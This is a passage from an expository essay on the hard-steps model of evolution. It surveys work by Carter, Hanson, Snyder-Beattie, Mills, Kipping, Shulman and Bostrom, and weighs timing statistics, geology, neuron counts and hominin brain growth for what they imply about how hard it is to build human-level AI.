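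On planets that succeed, the dates therefore look like n points placed at random in the window and put in order. These points divide the window into n + 1 gaps, including the time before the first step and the time after the last. The gaps all have the same distribution, so each averages T/(n + 1), and the r-th step happens on average at rT/(n + 1).

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, each with ten numbers.

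| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The last lock is ten times as hard as the one before it, but on successful attempts both take about 14 minutes, and about 14 minutes remain at the end. The easy locks take nearly their usual time. Similarly, a long gap in the fossil record may be a sign that a step was not easy, but we can't tell from its length whether the odds against the step were ten to one or a trillion to one.

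The hard-steps theory does not depend on evolution having had only a single route to intelligence. The statistician David Aldous proves this in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), though he calls the theory highly speculative. As Overcoming Bias' *New Hard Steps Results* explains, hard steps still take similar lengths of time when many paths compete at each stage. The same is true if a step's chance of success starts at zero and then grows steadily.

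### Six steps in six billion years

In his 2007 paper, Carter took Earth's window to be about 6 billion years long and proposed six hard steps. The gaps should then average 6/7 of a billion years, or about 0.86 billion. The table compares the model's average date for each step with the date of his candidate, counting from Earth's formation 4.5 billion years ago.

| Candidate | Average in the model (billions of years) | Approximate date on Earth (billions of years) |
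| --- | --- | --- |
| Life | 0.86 | Too early to date, but before 1.0 |
| Cyanobacteria | 1.71 | 1.0 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.57 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Sex | 3.43 | 3.3 |
| Large animals | 4.29 | 3.9 |
| Civilisation | 5.14 | 4.5 |
| Time left at the end | 0.86 | About 1 |

Most of the candidates come a little early, partly because a window of 6 billion years is too long if the Earth is 4.5 billion years old and has one billion left. With a window of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 0.79 billion years and the dates match better.

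This test is easy to pass, however, because the dates of the steps in the model typically vary by 0.7 to 1.1 billion years either way, so many other lists of steps would fit about as well. The gaps between steps are equal only on average, though people often describe the model as predicting even spacing. Six random points in 6 billion years leave, on average, a shortest gap of about 0.12 billion years and a longest of about 2.2 billion.

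The proposed hard steps are, if anything, spaced more evenly than chance would suggest. Mills and colleagues took the five most popular candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*) and found that the gaps between them averaged 0.84 billion years, with none shorter than about half a billion. Five random points in a window of 5.5 billion years would be that well separated only about 10% of the time. This may be because the history of life contains many transitions, and some researchers chose these five partly because they are evenly spaced.

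### How many hard steps?

The time left after the last hard step gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. If that time averages T/(n + 1), where T is the length of the habitable window, then n is about T divided by the time left, minus one. In 1983, Carter thought the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which would leave about half of the window. This suggested one hard step, or perhaps two.

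Later climate models predicted that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot for complex life much sooner. With one billion years left out of 5.5 billion, the formula gives 4.5 hard steps. Andrew Watson found in 2008 that four steps fitted best. Carter preferred five if we evolved entirely on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and spread here, though he thought anything from about four to eight was reasonable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that David Waltham later found that up to 12 steps fell within the 95% limits.

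Hanson had earlier suggested seven to nine steps, based on gaps of about 0.3 billion years. But that implied the Earth had only about 0.3 billion years left, well below current estimates. The number may have to come down again. According to a recent climate study cited by Kipping (2025) in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, as much as 1.8 billion years could remain, and the formula would then give two or three steps.

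These estimates are loose because they rest on a single interval. If one billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, a single hard step would finish at least this late about 18% of the time, and 12 hard steps would leave at least this much time about 9% of the time. For 100 hard steps, the chance of leaving that much time is only about two in a billion, so one enormously improbable step would fit the dates much better. Within this model, then, we can be fairly confident that intelligence did not depend on hundreds of separate hard steps, in brains or elsewhere.

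### Estimating the odds from the dates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps first and estimated how long each would normally take, whereas earlier authors had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In their main example, the habitable window opened 4.2 billion years ago and will close a billion years from now. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and human intelligence at about the present.

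They began with a very wide range of possible waiting times for each step, from about five minutes, which is faster than bacteria divide, to 10^10 billion years. Their log-uniform prior treated every factor of ten in this range as equally likely before they looked at the dates, so a typical wait between 1 and 10 billion years was as probable as one between 10 and 100 billion.

They corrected for the observation selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would finish within the window.

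A simplified case with one step shows what the correction does. Suppose the step took 4.2 billion years in a window of 5.2 billion. If its expected waiting time were only 0.1 billion years, a delay this long would be almost impossible. If it were 1,000 billion years, the step would rarely happen within the window, but on the planets where it did, a date near 4.2 billion years would be about as likely as any other. An expected wait of a million billion years would fit the date about equally well. The date is therefore strong evidence against a very short expected wait, but it can't distinguish a long one from an extremely long one.

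The table gives their estimates of the chance that a planet like Earth completes all the steps in time. The first figure in each cell is the chance before considering the dates, and the second is the chance after.

| Steps included | Better than a 1% chance of success | Worse than one in 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life and intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 6% → 32% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 16% → 70% |
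| Life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 29% → 89% |

One in 10^24 is about one success among all the stars in the observable universe. But the last column depends heavily on the longest wait the researchers allowed. If they had set the limit at about 16 billion years instead of 10^10 billion, the three-step case would have given a 50% probability that the chance of success is better than 1%. They consider such a limit unrealistically low, because nobody understands these transitions well enough to rule out much longer waits. That is reasonable, but it means that the dates are mainly evidence against short waits, and that most of the case for astronomically bad odds comes from our ignorance of biology.

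The dates themselves are uncertain. When the researchers allowed life to have started at any time in the first 900 million years of the window, the result was consistent with life being either common or rare. But even if eukaryotes turned out to be 3 billion years old, the expected wait for them could still exceed 1,000 billion years.

They then tested whether a shortage of oxygen could explain the delay. In their most extreme version, vertebrates could not evolve on land until oxygen had risen about 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until those vertebrates appeared 0.34 billion years ago. Each step then took less than half a billion years, which made quick steps look more plausible. They still assigned over 60% of the probability to odds worse than one in 10^12, but their usual prior for two steps had already put about 34% there, so the dates account for only part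 of that figure.

The model also leads to a testable prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. Their planets could have windows over 100 times as long as Earth's. The chance of completing n hard steps grows roughly as T^n, so a window 100 times as long multiplies that chance by about 10,000 for two steps and 10 billion for five. If red dwarf planets were as habitable as Earth, we should expect to be living on one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, such as violent flares from the star, makes those planets far less suitable for complex life.

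### Did life start too early to be a hard step?

Life seems to have appeared soon after the Earth had oceans. This suggests that its origin was easy, but less strongly if later steps needed billions of years, because then only planets where life started early would have had time for observers to evolve. To measure how much evidence remains after allowing for this, Kipping compared a fast origin of life with a slow one, assuming that a single further process, at an unknown rate, led from life to intelligence.

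Kipping's formula for the smallest possible odds in favour of a fast origin is usually T/(2t), where T is the length of Earth's habitable window and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. If T is 5.3 billion years, fossils from 3.7 billion years ago make t 0.7 billion years and the odds 3.8 to 1. Carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago raise the odds to 8.7 to 1. A 2024 genetic study estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Kipping found that, with the 2024 date, the odds stay above that level however long the Earth remains habitable, though he cautions that the date may not hold up.

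The result is weaker if there were several hard steps after life began. The 2 in his formula reflects a slow origin of life followed by one other slow process. If life was the first of five hard steps, similar reasoning gives roughly T/(5t), or odds of about 5 to 1. Each further hard step takes time, so an early start is less surprising even if life is very unlikely to start at all.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) also finds that life's early appearance on Earth does not rule out a rare origin. In its approach, a reasoner takes into account everything she knows about herself and the fact that she is one of all the observers who exist. Her existence is then evidence against life starting so rarely that there would probably be no observers anywhere, but it does little to distinguish a universe full of life from one where life is rare.

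Brewer and colleagues show that Kipping's formula and an earlier one by Brewer are compatible, because each is derived by taking different facts as known. If life took 0.5 billion years to appear in a 5.5-billion-year window, a simplified version of Kipping's formula gives a ratio of only about 4 to 1 in favour of the best-fitting rate over an almost zero rate. That ratio is too small to rule out very low rates for someone who starts out considering a wide range of them plausible. Brewer and colleagues add that our appearance near the end of the window is weak evidence that the path from life to intelligence is slow.

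Even if life did begin easily, the later steps, some of which matter more for AI, could still have been hard.

### Could the delays have been geological?

Mills and colleagues dispute both main reasons for believing in hard steps: the candidates seem to have happened only once, and they took so long to occur.

A trait may seem to have evolved only once because the other groups that evolved it died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that innovations that seem to have evolved once are more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. He also studied fairly recent innovations that had evolved many times, such as a shell "tooth" that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups that evolved such an innovation independently and left fossils, 50% to 75% had five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace. Another study estimated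 that life could have begun at least ten times on Earth with only one line surviving.

Alternatively, the first group to evolve a trait may have stopped others from doing so. Newly formed life would have little chance today against bacteria that have been evolving for billions of years. Early organisms may also have prevented life from starting again, since the oxygen they released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. In either case, a step could be easy and still have happened only once.

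Mills and colleagues propose that the waits were long because each step became possible only once the environment could support it. The air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals probably could not have evolved before then, and people could not have survived long in the air before about 400 million years ago. The oceans may also have been too hot for cyanobacteria at first. Some chemical evidence suggests that early seas were above 70 °C, roughly the most that modern cyanobacteria can tolerate, although many climate models give 0 to 40 °C.

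Oxygen can explain only part of these waits. There was probably enough for eukaryotes by 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest generally accepted fossils are about half a billion years younger. By some estimates, there was enough for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, though other estimates put the rise in oxygen much closer to their origin. Humans evolved 400 million years after the air became suitable for them. Mills and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as a lack of nutrients, and acknowledge that they have not disproved the hard-steps model.

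Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already argued that any rival model must explain why intelligence, eukaryotes and other transitions all took a sizeable fraction of Earth's habitable lifetime. Hanson replied similarly to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any one transition might have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps to be similar to each other and to the time Earth has left.

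The similar gaps are weak evidence, given how people choose the candidates. The match between the gaps and the time left before the Earth becomes too hot is harder to explain away. Oxygen levels depended on factors such as photosynthesis, volcanoes and the cooling of the Earth's interior, while the end of the habitable window depends mainly on the Sun. If oxygen had risen half as fast, the Earth might have become too hot before people could evolve. Mills and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether the Earth changed quickly or slowly compared with other planets with life. If most of those planets change too slowly, the low odds would come from geology, and Mills and colleagues accept that this would be another version of the hard-steps model.

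The two explanations can also both be partly right. As Overcoming Bias points out, we should subtract time spent waiting for suitable conditions from the window, which means fewer hard steps fit the dates. Suppose no hard step after the origin of life was possible until 2.2 billion years ago. The window would then be 3.2 billion years long, including the billion years still to come, and we should expect about two hard steps in it. If the wait lasted until 0.8 billion years ago, we should expect about one, and zero would be unsurprising.

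Geological delays reduce the number of hard steps we should expect, but any that remain must fall later, when animals and their nervous systems were evolving. This weakens the case that such delays make the evolutionary argument for AI more secure.

### Before brains or after them?

Most of the candidate hard steps that are well spaced in time came before brains. Life, photosynthesis, eukaryotes and sex had all appeared by about 1.2 billion years ago, and nervous systems probably appeared at least half a billion years later. If those earlier transitions were the hard steps, most of the luck in our evolutionary history was in steps that AI engineers don't need to repeat.

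But we can't use the model to show that these transitions were the hard steps. They are on the list largely because they left fossils or chemical traces, or because their descendants are so different from everything else. A lucky change in how neurons learn might have left no trace in the rocks, and it could have been a million times less likely than the origin of eukaryotes without changing the expected dates.

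Animals and nervous systems are especially difficult to separate by date. The first nervous systems evolved at most about 40 million years after large animals appear in the fossil record, and at most about 240 million years after the animal lineage probably split off. With six hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, a given gap has about a 4% chance of being shorter than 40 million years and about a 24% chance of being shorter than 240 million. So it would be somewhat surprising if both were hard steps, but if only one was, the dates would look much the same whichever it was.

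Even a short gap doesn't prove that a step was easy, because hard steps could come close together if catastrophes can undo a transition. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall model this in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Suppose catastrophes would wipe out a fragile new form of life about once every 100 million years. On the planets where the next step happened in time to save it, that step would follow within about 100 million years on average, however unlikely it was.

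A hard step could also have occurred since nervous systems appeared. If human intelligence was the last hard step and evolved only recently, the earlier hard steps would be spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of these earlier steps fell within the last 600 million years is about 25% if there were three hard steps in total, and about 51% if there were six.

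Hanson looked for such a step among the ancestors of mammals and birds. Relative to body size, brains in both groups have grown fairly steadily since the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. He inferred that if large brains depended on a hard step, it probably happened before the two lineages separated about 300 million years ago. A step at that time would fit his dates, but his candidate was the kind of egg that allowed vertebrates to breed on dry land, which has no bearing on how hard AI is to build.

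## Does the short span of human evolution count against a hard step near the end?

The human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage 6 to 7 million years ago, after more than 99.8% of Earth's history to date had passed. Some of what enables people to make computers, when chimpanzees make only simple tools, must have evolved since then. If that change took a trillion-to-one accident, engineers might need to find an equivalent, and ordinary research might produce nothing more capable than an artificial ape. A few million years seems very little time for anything so unlikely to happen. Whether that counts against a late hard step depends on what had to be in place before the step could occur.

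### At most one hard step since the chimpanzees

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Suppose there were six hard steps and the last produced people at about the present. In the model, each of the other five is equally likely to have occurred at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. Each has a 0.13% chance of falling in the last 6 million years, so the chance that at least one of them fell in that period is about 0.7%. Even with 12 hard steps, that chance is only about 1.5%.

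The inference is weaker for longer periods. In his slides, Shulman also says there has probably been at most one hard step since the first primates, which he dates to between 55 and 85 million years ago. With six hard steps, the chance of a second one in that time is 6% to 9%. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall allow one or two in the past 500 million years, and the same arithmetic gives about a 10% chance of more than two.

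This is good news for AI researchers, because it means toolmaking, language and abstract reasoning are very unlikely to have each required separate extraordinary luck in our lineage. But a single hard step can still be complicated. An improvement that needs three mutations, all harmful until the full set is present, counts as one step in the model.

### Why one late step remains possible

The 0.7% figure applies only to the earlier hard steps. The same calculation doesn't give the chance of such a recent date for the last hard step, because anyone who works out the dates must live after that step, and will live soon after it if only easy steps separate it from science.

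A change in how brains work could be the last hard step on two planets, happening 3 billion years after one forms and 5 billion years after the other. If science follows 300,000 years later on both, the step will look equally recent to the inhabitants of each. Its recency is therefore not evidence against it being a hard step.

Researchers include a step near the present in their lists of hard steps. In his six-step scenario, Carter wrote that the last step would "in any case" be our own recent emergence as animals with very large brains. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise date the emergence of intelligence to about the present.

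The original theory also included a late hard step. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) proposed the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* takes the latter to mean a change in thinking and behaviour after the split from chimpanzees.

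The dates are slightly surprising for such a pair, but not enough to reject the theory. If the second step happened near the present, the first was equally likely to fall anywhere in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that it fell in the first 0.7 billion years, which is when the genetic code arose if life existed 3.8 billion years ago, is about 16%.

### Timing the step from its precondition

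A stronger argument is based on how long the last step took once it was possible. This argument goes beyond Shulman and Bostrom's inference and needs an extra premise about what the step required.

Suppose the step could not happen until some precondition appeared s years ago, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another L years. A hard step is about equally likely to happen in any year of that period. On planets where it happens in time, the chance that it comes within the first s years is therefore

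s/(s + L)

If the step needed an animal like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, s is about 6 million years. With L at 1 billion years, the chance is 6/1,006, or about 0.6%. On most planets where such a step succeeded, ape-like animals would have lived for hundreds of millions of years before any developed science, compared with only a few million years on Earth.

An easy step fits this timing much better. If its average wait is 10 million years, it has roughly a 5.5% chance of happening in a particular million-year period about 6 million years after the precondition, compared with 0.1% for a hard step. The date therefore favours this easy step by about 55 to 1. Someone who had thought the hard step nine times as likely as the easy one should now think the easy one about six times as likely as the hard one.

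That comparison favors the easy step, because 10 million years is close to the time the step actually took. A fairer test would allow any average wait from 1 million years to 10^10 billion years, the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, with every factor of ten equally likely. Ten of the 13 factors of ten are above 1 billion years, so the step starts with a 77% probability of being hard. The table shows how the date changes that probability for different preconditions.

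| What the step needed | Age (millions of years) | Chance that a hard step comes this soon | Probability that the step was hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal like our common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.6% | 12% |
| A great ape | 15 | 1.5% | 26% |
| An early primate | 65 | 6% | 60% |
| A mammal | 280 | 22% | 86% |
| An animal | 600 | 38% | 94% |

If the step required only that mammals existed, its late date makes it more likely that the step was hard. An easy step that takes a few million years on average would have happened much earlier.

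These probabilities also depend on the upper limit for the average wait. If that limit were 1,000 billion years, the step would start with a 50% probability of being hard, and the figure for the first row would fall from 12% to about 4%.

The argument resembles the one from life's early start, but Brewer and colleagues found that an early start is compatible with a rare origin. The timing of human evolution could be stronger evidence, because 6 million years is a much smaller share of the time available, but only if the precondition arose that recently.

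### Did the step need an ape?

The split from chimpanzees is the point where our lineage parted from that of our closest surviving relatives, not a biological threshold. If chimpanzees and bonobos had died out, people would measure human evolution from the older split with gorillas, though our brains would have the same history. The argument depends on when some animal first had a brain in which the last step could have happened.

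There is some reason to think this was recent. A change that improves planning, communication or the ability to combine ideas may be of little use to an animal such as a shrew, which cannot learn much from its companions or do much with its hands. Apes could do both before the human lineage began.

But apes were not the only candidates. Mills and colleagues point out that wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze, and that many species besides primates can solve puzzle boxes. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If the last step could have happened in a brain like Betty's, s is the time since such brains first evolved. Nobody knows when that was, because problem-solving leaves little trace in fossils, but it could have been well before the first great apes.

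In his 1983 paper, Carter suspected that many developments in our ancestry were unnecessary for civilisation. He saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have developed it. If he was right, counting from the first apes understates how long the last step took.

A precondition is also easy to choose after the fact. Every event has something shortly before it, and choosing the most recent candidate makes s as small as possible. A candidate counts only if the last step could not have happened without it. Nobody has shown this for our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so the rows for great apes and early primates seem a better guide than the first row. On those assumptions, the date is moderate evidence against a late hard step.

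### How long would the opportunity have lasted?

The argument also depends on L, the time that was left. Shulman and Bostrom call 1 billion years an upper bound, because something else might have ended the habitable window much sooner, especially for large mammals. Some climate modellers expect the continents to join into a new supercontinent in about 250 million years, leaving most land too hot for mammals. If L is 250 million years, the chance of a hard step coming as soon as it did is about 2.3% counting from the common ancestor with chimpanzees, 6% from great apes and 21% from early primates.

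Other researchers have considered an early end to habitability for different reasons. Carter noted in 1983 that scientists poorly understood what causes ice ages, and that the Earth might be about to become too hot or too cold. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) considers whether geological processes usually end a planet's habitable period before its star does. If so, that might explain why we do not live near a red dwarf.

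However, if the window closed early, it would also be a coincidence that we arrived just before the end. With six hard steps, observers would arrive in the last 250 million years of the window about 28% of the time, but in the last 20 million only about 3% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to object that mammals may have a shorter future, but hard to believe that it is short enough to make the argument worthless. The future could also be longer than 1 billion years. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of up to 1.9 billion, which would lower the 0.6% figure to 0.3%.

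The animals that could take the last step might have died out long before the Earth became uninhabitable. Suppose apes were the only possible candidates, tended to die out about 10 million years after they appeared, and would never have evolved again. Even a trillion-to-one step would then have had to happen within that time or not at all. On the planets where it did happen, its dates would look like those of an easy step with an average wait of 10 million years, so the easy step would lose its 55 to 1 advantage.

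But clever animals have evolved more than once. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem comparable to great apes in some ways, so other animals would probably have reached a similar level if the apes had died out. If 20 such opportunities were going to arise before the Earth became too hot, and ours was the first, a hard step would have had only about a 5% chance of happening in the first one. The objection succeeds only if ape-level minds are both short-lived and very unlikely to evolve again, and the second condition fits poorly with what we know about other animals.

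### Opportunities that come and go

The formula assumes that the step was equally likely in every year after its precondition appeared. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the number of animal lineages that could evolve intelligence may have changed over time. If so, we should count opportunities instead of years.

Climate could have made the last step more likely in the recent past than it was before. Large ice sheets have advanced and retreated in the northern hemisphere for roughly the past 3 million years, and the changing climate may have favored animals that could adapt quickly. If the last step could happen only in such a climate, and Earth would have another 50 million years of it before becoming too hot, a hard step would come within the first 3 million years about 6% of the time, ten times as often as in the original calculation.

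A steady increase in opportunities would instead make such an early success less likely. If a step's chance of success starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, as in the extended model that Overcoming Bias describes, the chance of it happening this soon is the square of s/(s + L). For early primates, that chance falls from 6% to about 0.4%. Brains have grown in many lineages of mammals and birds since the asteroid impact, so the future might have held far more candidates than the past, in which case we arrived surprisingly early for a hard step.

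It is hard to say which effect was larger. The ice-age explanation works only if the step depended on a particular climate, whereas the number of large-brained animals probably matters to any theory of how human intelligence evolved. But more large-brained lineages would not have made the last step more likely if it could happen only in an ape, and there were more kinds of ape 15 million years ago than there are today.

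### Why are there no rivals?

If human-level intelligence were easy to evolve from an ape or a crow, we might expect another living species to have it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to evolve it may prevent others from doing so. People have caused mass extinctions, and all other hominins have died out. Our technology also gives us most of the advantages a second clever toolmaker might have gained.

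People spread around the world so quickly that another human-level species would have had little time to appear first. If the average wait for such a species is 10 million years, the chance of one appearing in the 300,000 years since the earliest known *Homo sapiens* is about 3%. Even with an average wait of 1 million years, the chance is about 26%. The absence of rivals is therefore weak evidence that the last step was hard, unless we already thought it was extremely easy.

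Mills and colleagues suggest that intelligence like ours may have evolved several times among hominins, or among primates more generally, and that humans then shut out the other species by taking over the niche. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If Neanderthals evolved human-like thinking separately, that would be strong evidence against a hard step. But they were close relatives of ours, and both species could have inherited the important change from a common ancestor.

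Also, if another species had taken our place before we evolved, we would not be here to observe it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with estimating the risk of disasters that would have wiped out our ancestors. People will never find such a disaster in their own past, so they may underestimate how common they are. Similarly, we may underestimate how often human-level intelligence evolves if we count only cases that still allowed us to evolve.

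Whales and dolphins are a partial exception because they lack limbs suited to making technology. A dolphin with human-level intelligence could not have smelted metal and taken over the land, so it would not have stopped people from evolving. The absence of such dolphins is therefore a little more informative than the absence of a second toolmaking ape. It suggests that large brains and complex social lives do not quickly lead to human-level intelligence in every lineage, perhaps because an animal without hands gains less from that intelligence.

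### Hard for evolution and slow for engineers

The six million years since the human lineage split from chimpanzees is ample time for ordinary natural selection. At 25 years per generation, it amounts to about 240,000 generations. Carter estimated in 1983 that a selective advantage of about 1% could produce major changes within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years in humans. If each small improvement to the brain was useful, our ancestors could have evolved many of them without unusual luck.

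But a step that evolution took easily could still be slow for engineers. Suppose there were 100,000 apes in each generation and the step took an average of 10 million years. That is 400,000 generations, or about 40 billion lives. Engineers using only trial and error and testing a million designs a year would need about 40,000 years to try as many. Evidence against a hard step therefore counts against trillion-to-one luck, but it does not show that the step needed only a few trials.

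A step that is hard for evolution in apes can also be quick for an engineer. The two-mutation fitness valley described earlier took about a billion generations to cross. For apes that would be 25 billion years, about five times Earth's entire habitable window, though sexual reproduction might shorten that time. An engineer running one test per second could try every pair of 1,000 possible changes in less than a week.

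## Is the human brain an enlarged ape brain or a new design?

Two evolutionary steps can have the same date but need very different amounts of luck, and that difference may show in brains and genes. If human intelligence evolved easily from ape intelligence, we should find more of what apes already have, such as more neurons of the usual types, produced by many genetic changes that each helped a little. If it took extraordinary luck, we might find a mechanism that no other animal has, or a set of changes that did no good until all of them were in place.

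Biologists can look for these signs by counting neurons, comparing genomes and adding human genes to other animals. The results are more direct evidence than the dates, but they can't be conclusive, because a new mechanism may be easy to evolve and a very lucky change may be too subtle to notice.

### Counting neurons

Neuroscientists used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting cells in thin slices and scaling up. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced another method. They break brain tissue down in detergent into an even suspension of cell nuclei, then dye the nuclei and count them in small samples. An antibody marks the nuclei that came from neurons. In 2009, Herculano-Houzel's group used this method to estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons.

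That figure comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so few brains, the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. Even at the low end of Goriely's overall range, 61 billion, humans would have about twice as many.

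Our ancestors could add neurons without an enormous increase in brain size because they were primates. In a 2021 online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, Shulman cited Herculano-Houzel's figures, in which brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of about 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent's brain would weigh about 40 times as much, and a primate's about 13 times. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons in a brain of about 2 grams, so a rodent with 86 billion would need a brain of about 30 kg. A capuchin monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a capybara, which is a rodent, though the monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's 76.

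*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion neurons in the whale's cortex, about as many as the rules for other mammals predict. The researchers applied the newer method to half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. Whales had seemed to break the pattern because earlier researchers, who counted cells in slices, had reported 12.8 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale and more than 37 billion, over twice the human number, in a pilot whale.

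| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1.2 to 1.5 kg | 16 billion | 86 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | 0.4 to 0.5 kg | 8 billion | About 30 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | About 7 billion, from a count of one hemisphere | Not included here |
| African elephant | 4 to 5 kg | 5.6 billion | 257 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 57 billion |

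An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because its trunk is so complicated to control. People have the most cortical neurons, and the cortex is the part of the brain most responsible for reasoning and planning. The human lead is less certain than the table suggests, because *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average human counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and the lowest is not far above a gorilla's count.

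The human brain also has about the mass that the primate rule predicts for its number of neurons, and the usual primate balance between the cortex and other regions. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates", although it has more neurons than any other primate brain. These findings favour enlargement over a new design, but they are weaker evidence about how the neurons are connected, because the method for counting neurons first destroys all their connections.

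Dense packing of neurons also lets signals cross the brain sooner. It was probably not a hard step, because birds, as Shulman noted, also have unusually many neurons for their brain mass, and they evolved this separately from primates. He described dense packing as an improvement in hardware rather than software, and computer engineers have their own ways of packing parts closely.

### Growth in the fossil record

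Fossil skulls show how quickly our ancestors' brains grew. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the Lucy fossil, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres more than 3 million years ago, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Early members of our genus had brains of 600 to 700 cubic centimetres about 2 million years ago, and *Homo erectus* had roughly 900 to 1,000 about 1 million years ago. People today average about 1,350.

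Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over 3 million years, or about 120,000 generations, which is an average increase of about 0.001% per generation. Brain sizes among living people typically vary by about 10%, so selection had plenty of variation to work with and only needed to favor larger brains slightly. Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the growth happened gradually within species, rather than in jumps when new species appeared. We should expect this pattern if each small enlargement was useful.

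Brain size can't be the only thing that matters, however. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from Indonesia, had a brain of only about 400 cubic centimetres, yet archaeologists found stone tools with its remains. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest (1,014 grams) had about 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. So the size of a fossil skull is only a rough guide to how many neurons the brain had, and a poorer guide to what it could do.

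### What a larger brain costs

Shulman argues that even if brains are easy to enlarge, few animals have evolved larger ones because the energy demands and the risk of early death described earlier usually outweigh the benefits.

Even for people, the benefit of a slightly larger brain is modest. Shulman told Patel that the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.25 to 0.3. He estimated that doubling the human brain might raise ability by two standard deviations, roughly from the average to the top 2 or 3%, while raising the brain's share of the body's energy from 20% to 40%. The ability estimate extends the correlation far beyond the range of real human brains, so it is only a rough guide. For a forager facing a famine, the extra energy needed could easily outweigh the added ability.

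Shulman thinks our ancestors escaped this trap because language and technology made intelligence more valuable. A child who can learn useful skills from many adults gets more from a large brain, and those skills bring in the food to support it. Larger brains then helped our ancestors develop more technology, which made intelligence more valuable again.

His explanation works less well for elephants. He compared them with workers in different jobs, where the correlation between intelligence and success is perhaps 0.6 for scientists and 0.2 for people doing simple manual work, and guessed that it is 0.05 to 0.1 for elephants. On those figures, an elephant would gain a tenth to a quarter as much from being clever as a person does. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person and uses roughly 12 to 16 times as much energy, so a brain that uses 20 watts would take less than 2% of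 its energy. The brain's share of energy use falls by a larger factor than the benefit does, so a human-like brain should be more worthwhile for an elephant than for a person.

Part of the answer may be that elephants' neurons are less densely packed than primates'. To match the number of neurons in our cortex, an elephant would need nearly three times as many as it has. If its cortex grew by the rodent rule, in which mass rises as the number of neurons to the power of 1.7, the cortex would become about six times as heavy. That would be a burden even for an elephant, but nobody has worked out whether it would outweigh the benefits.

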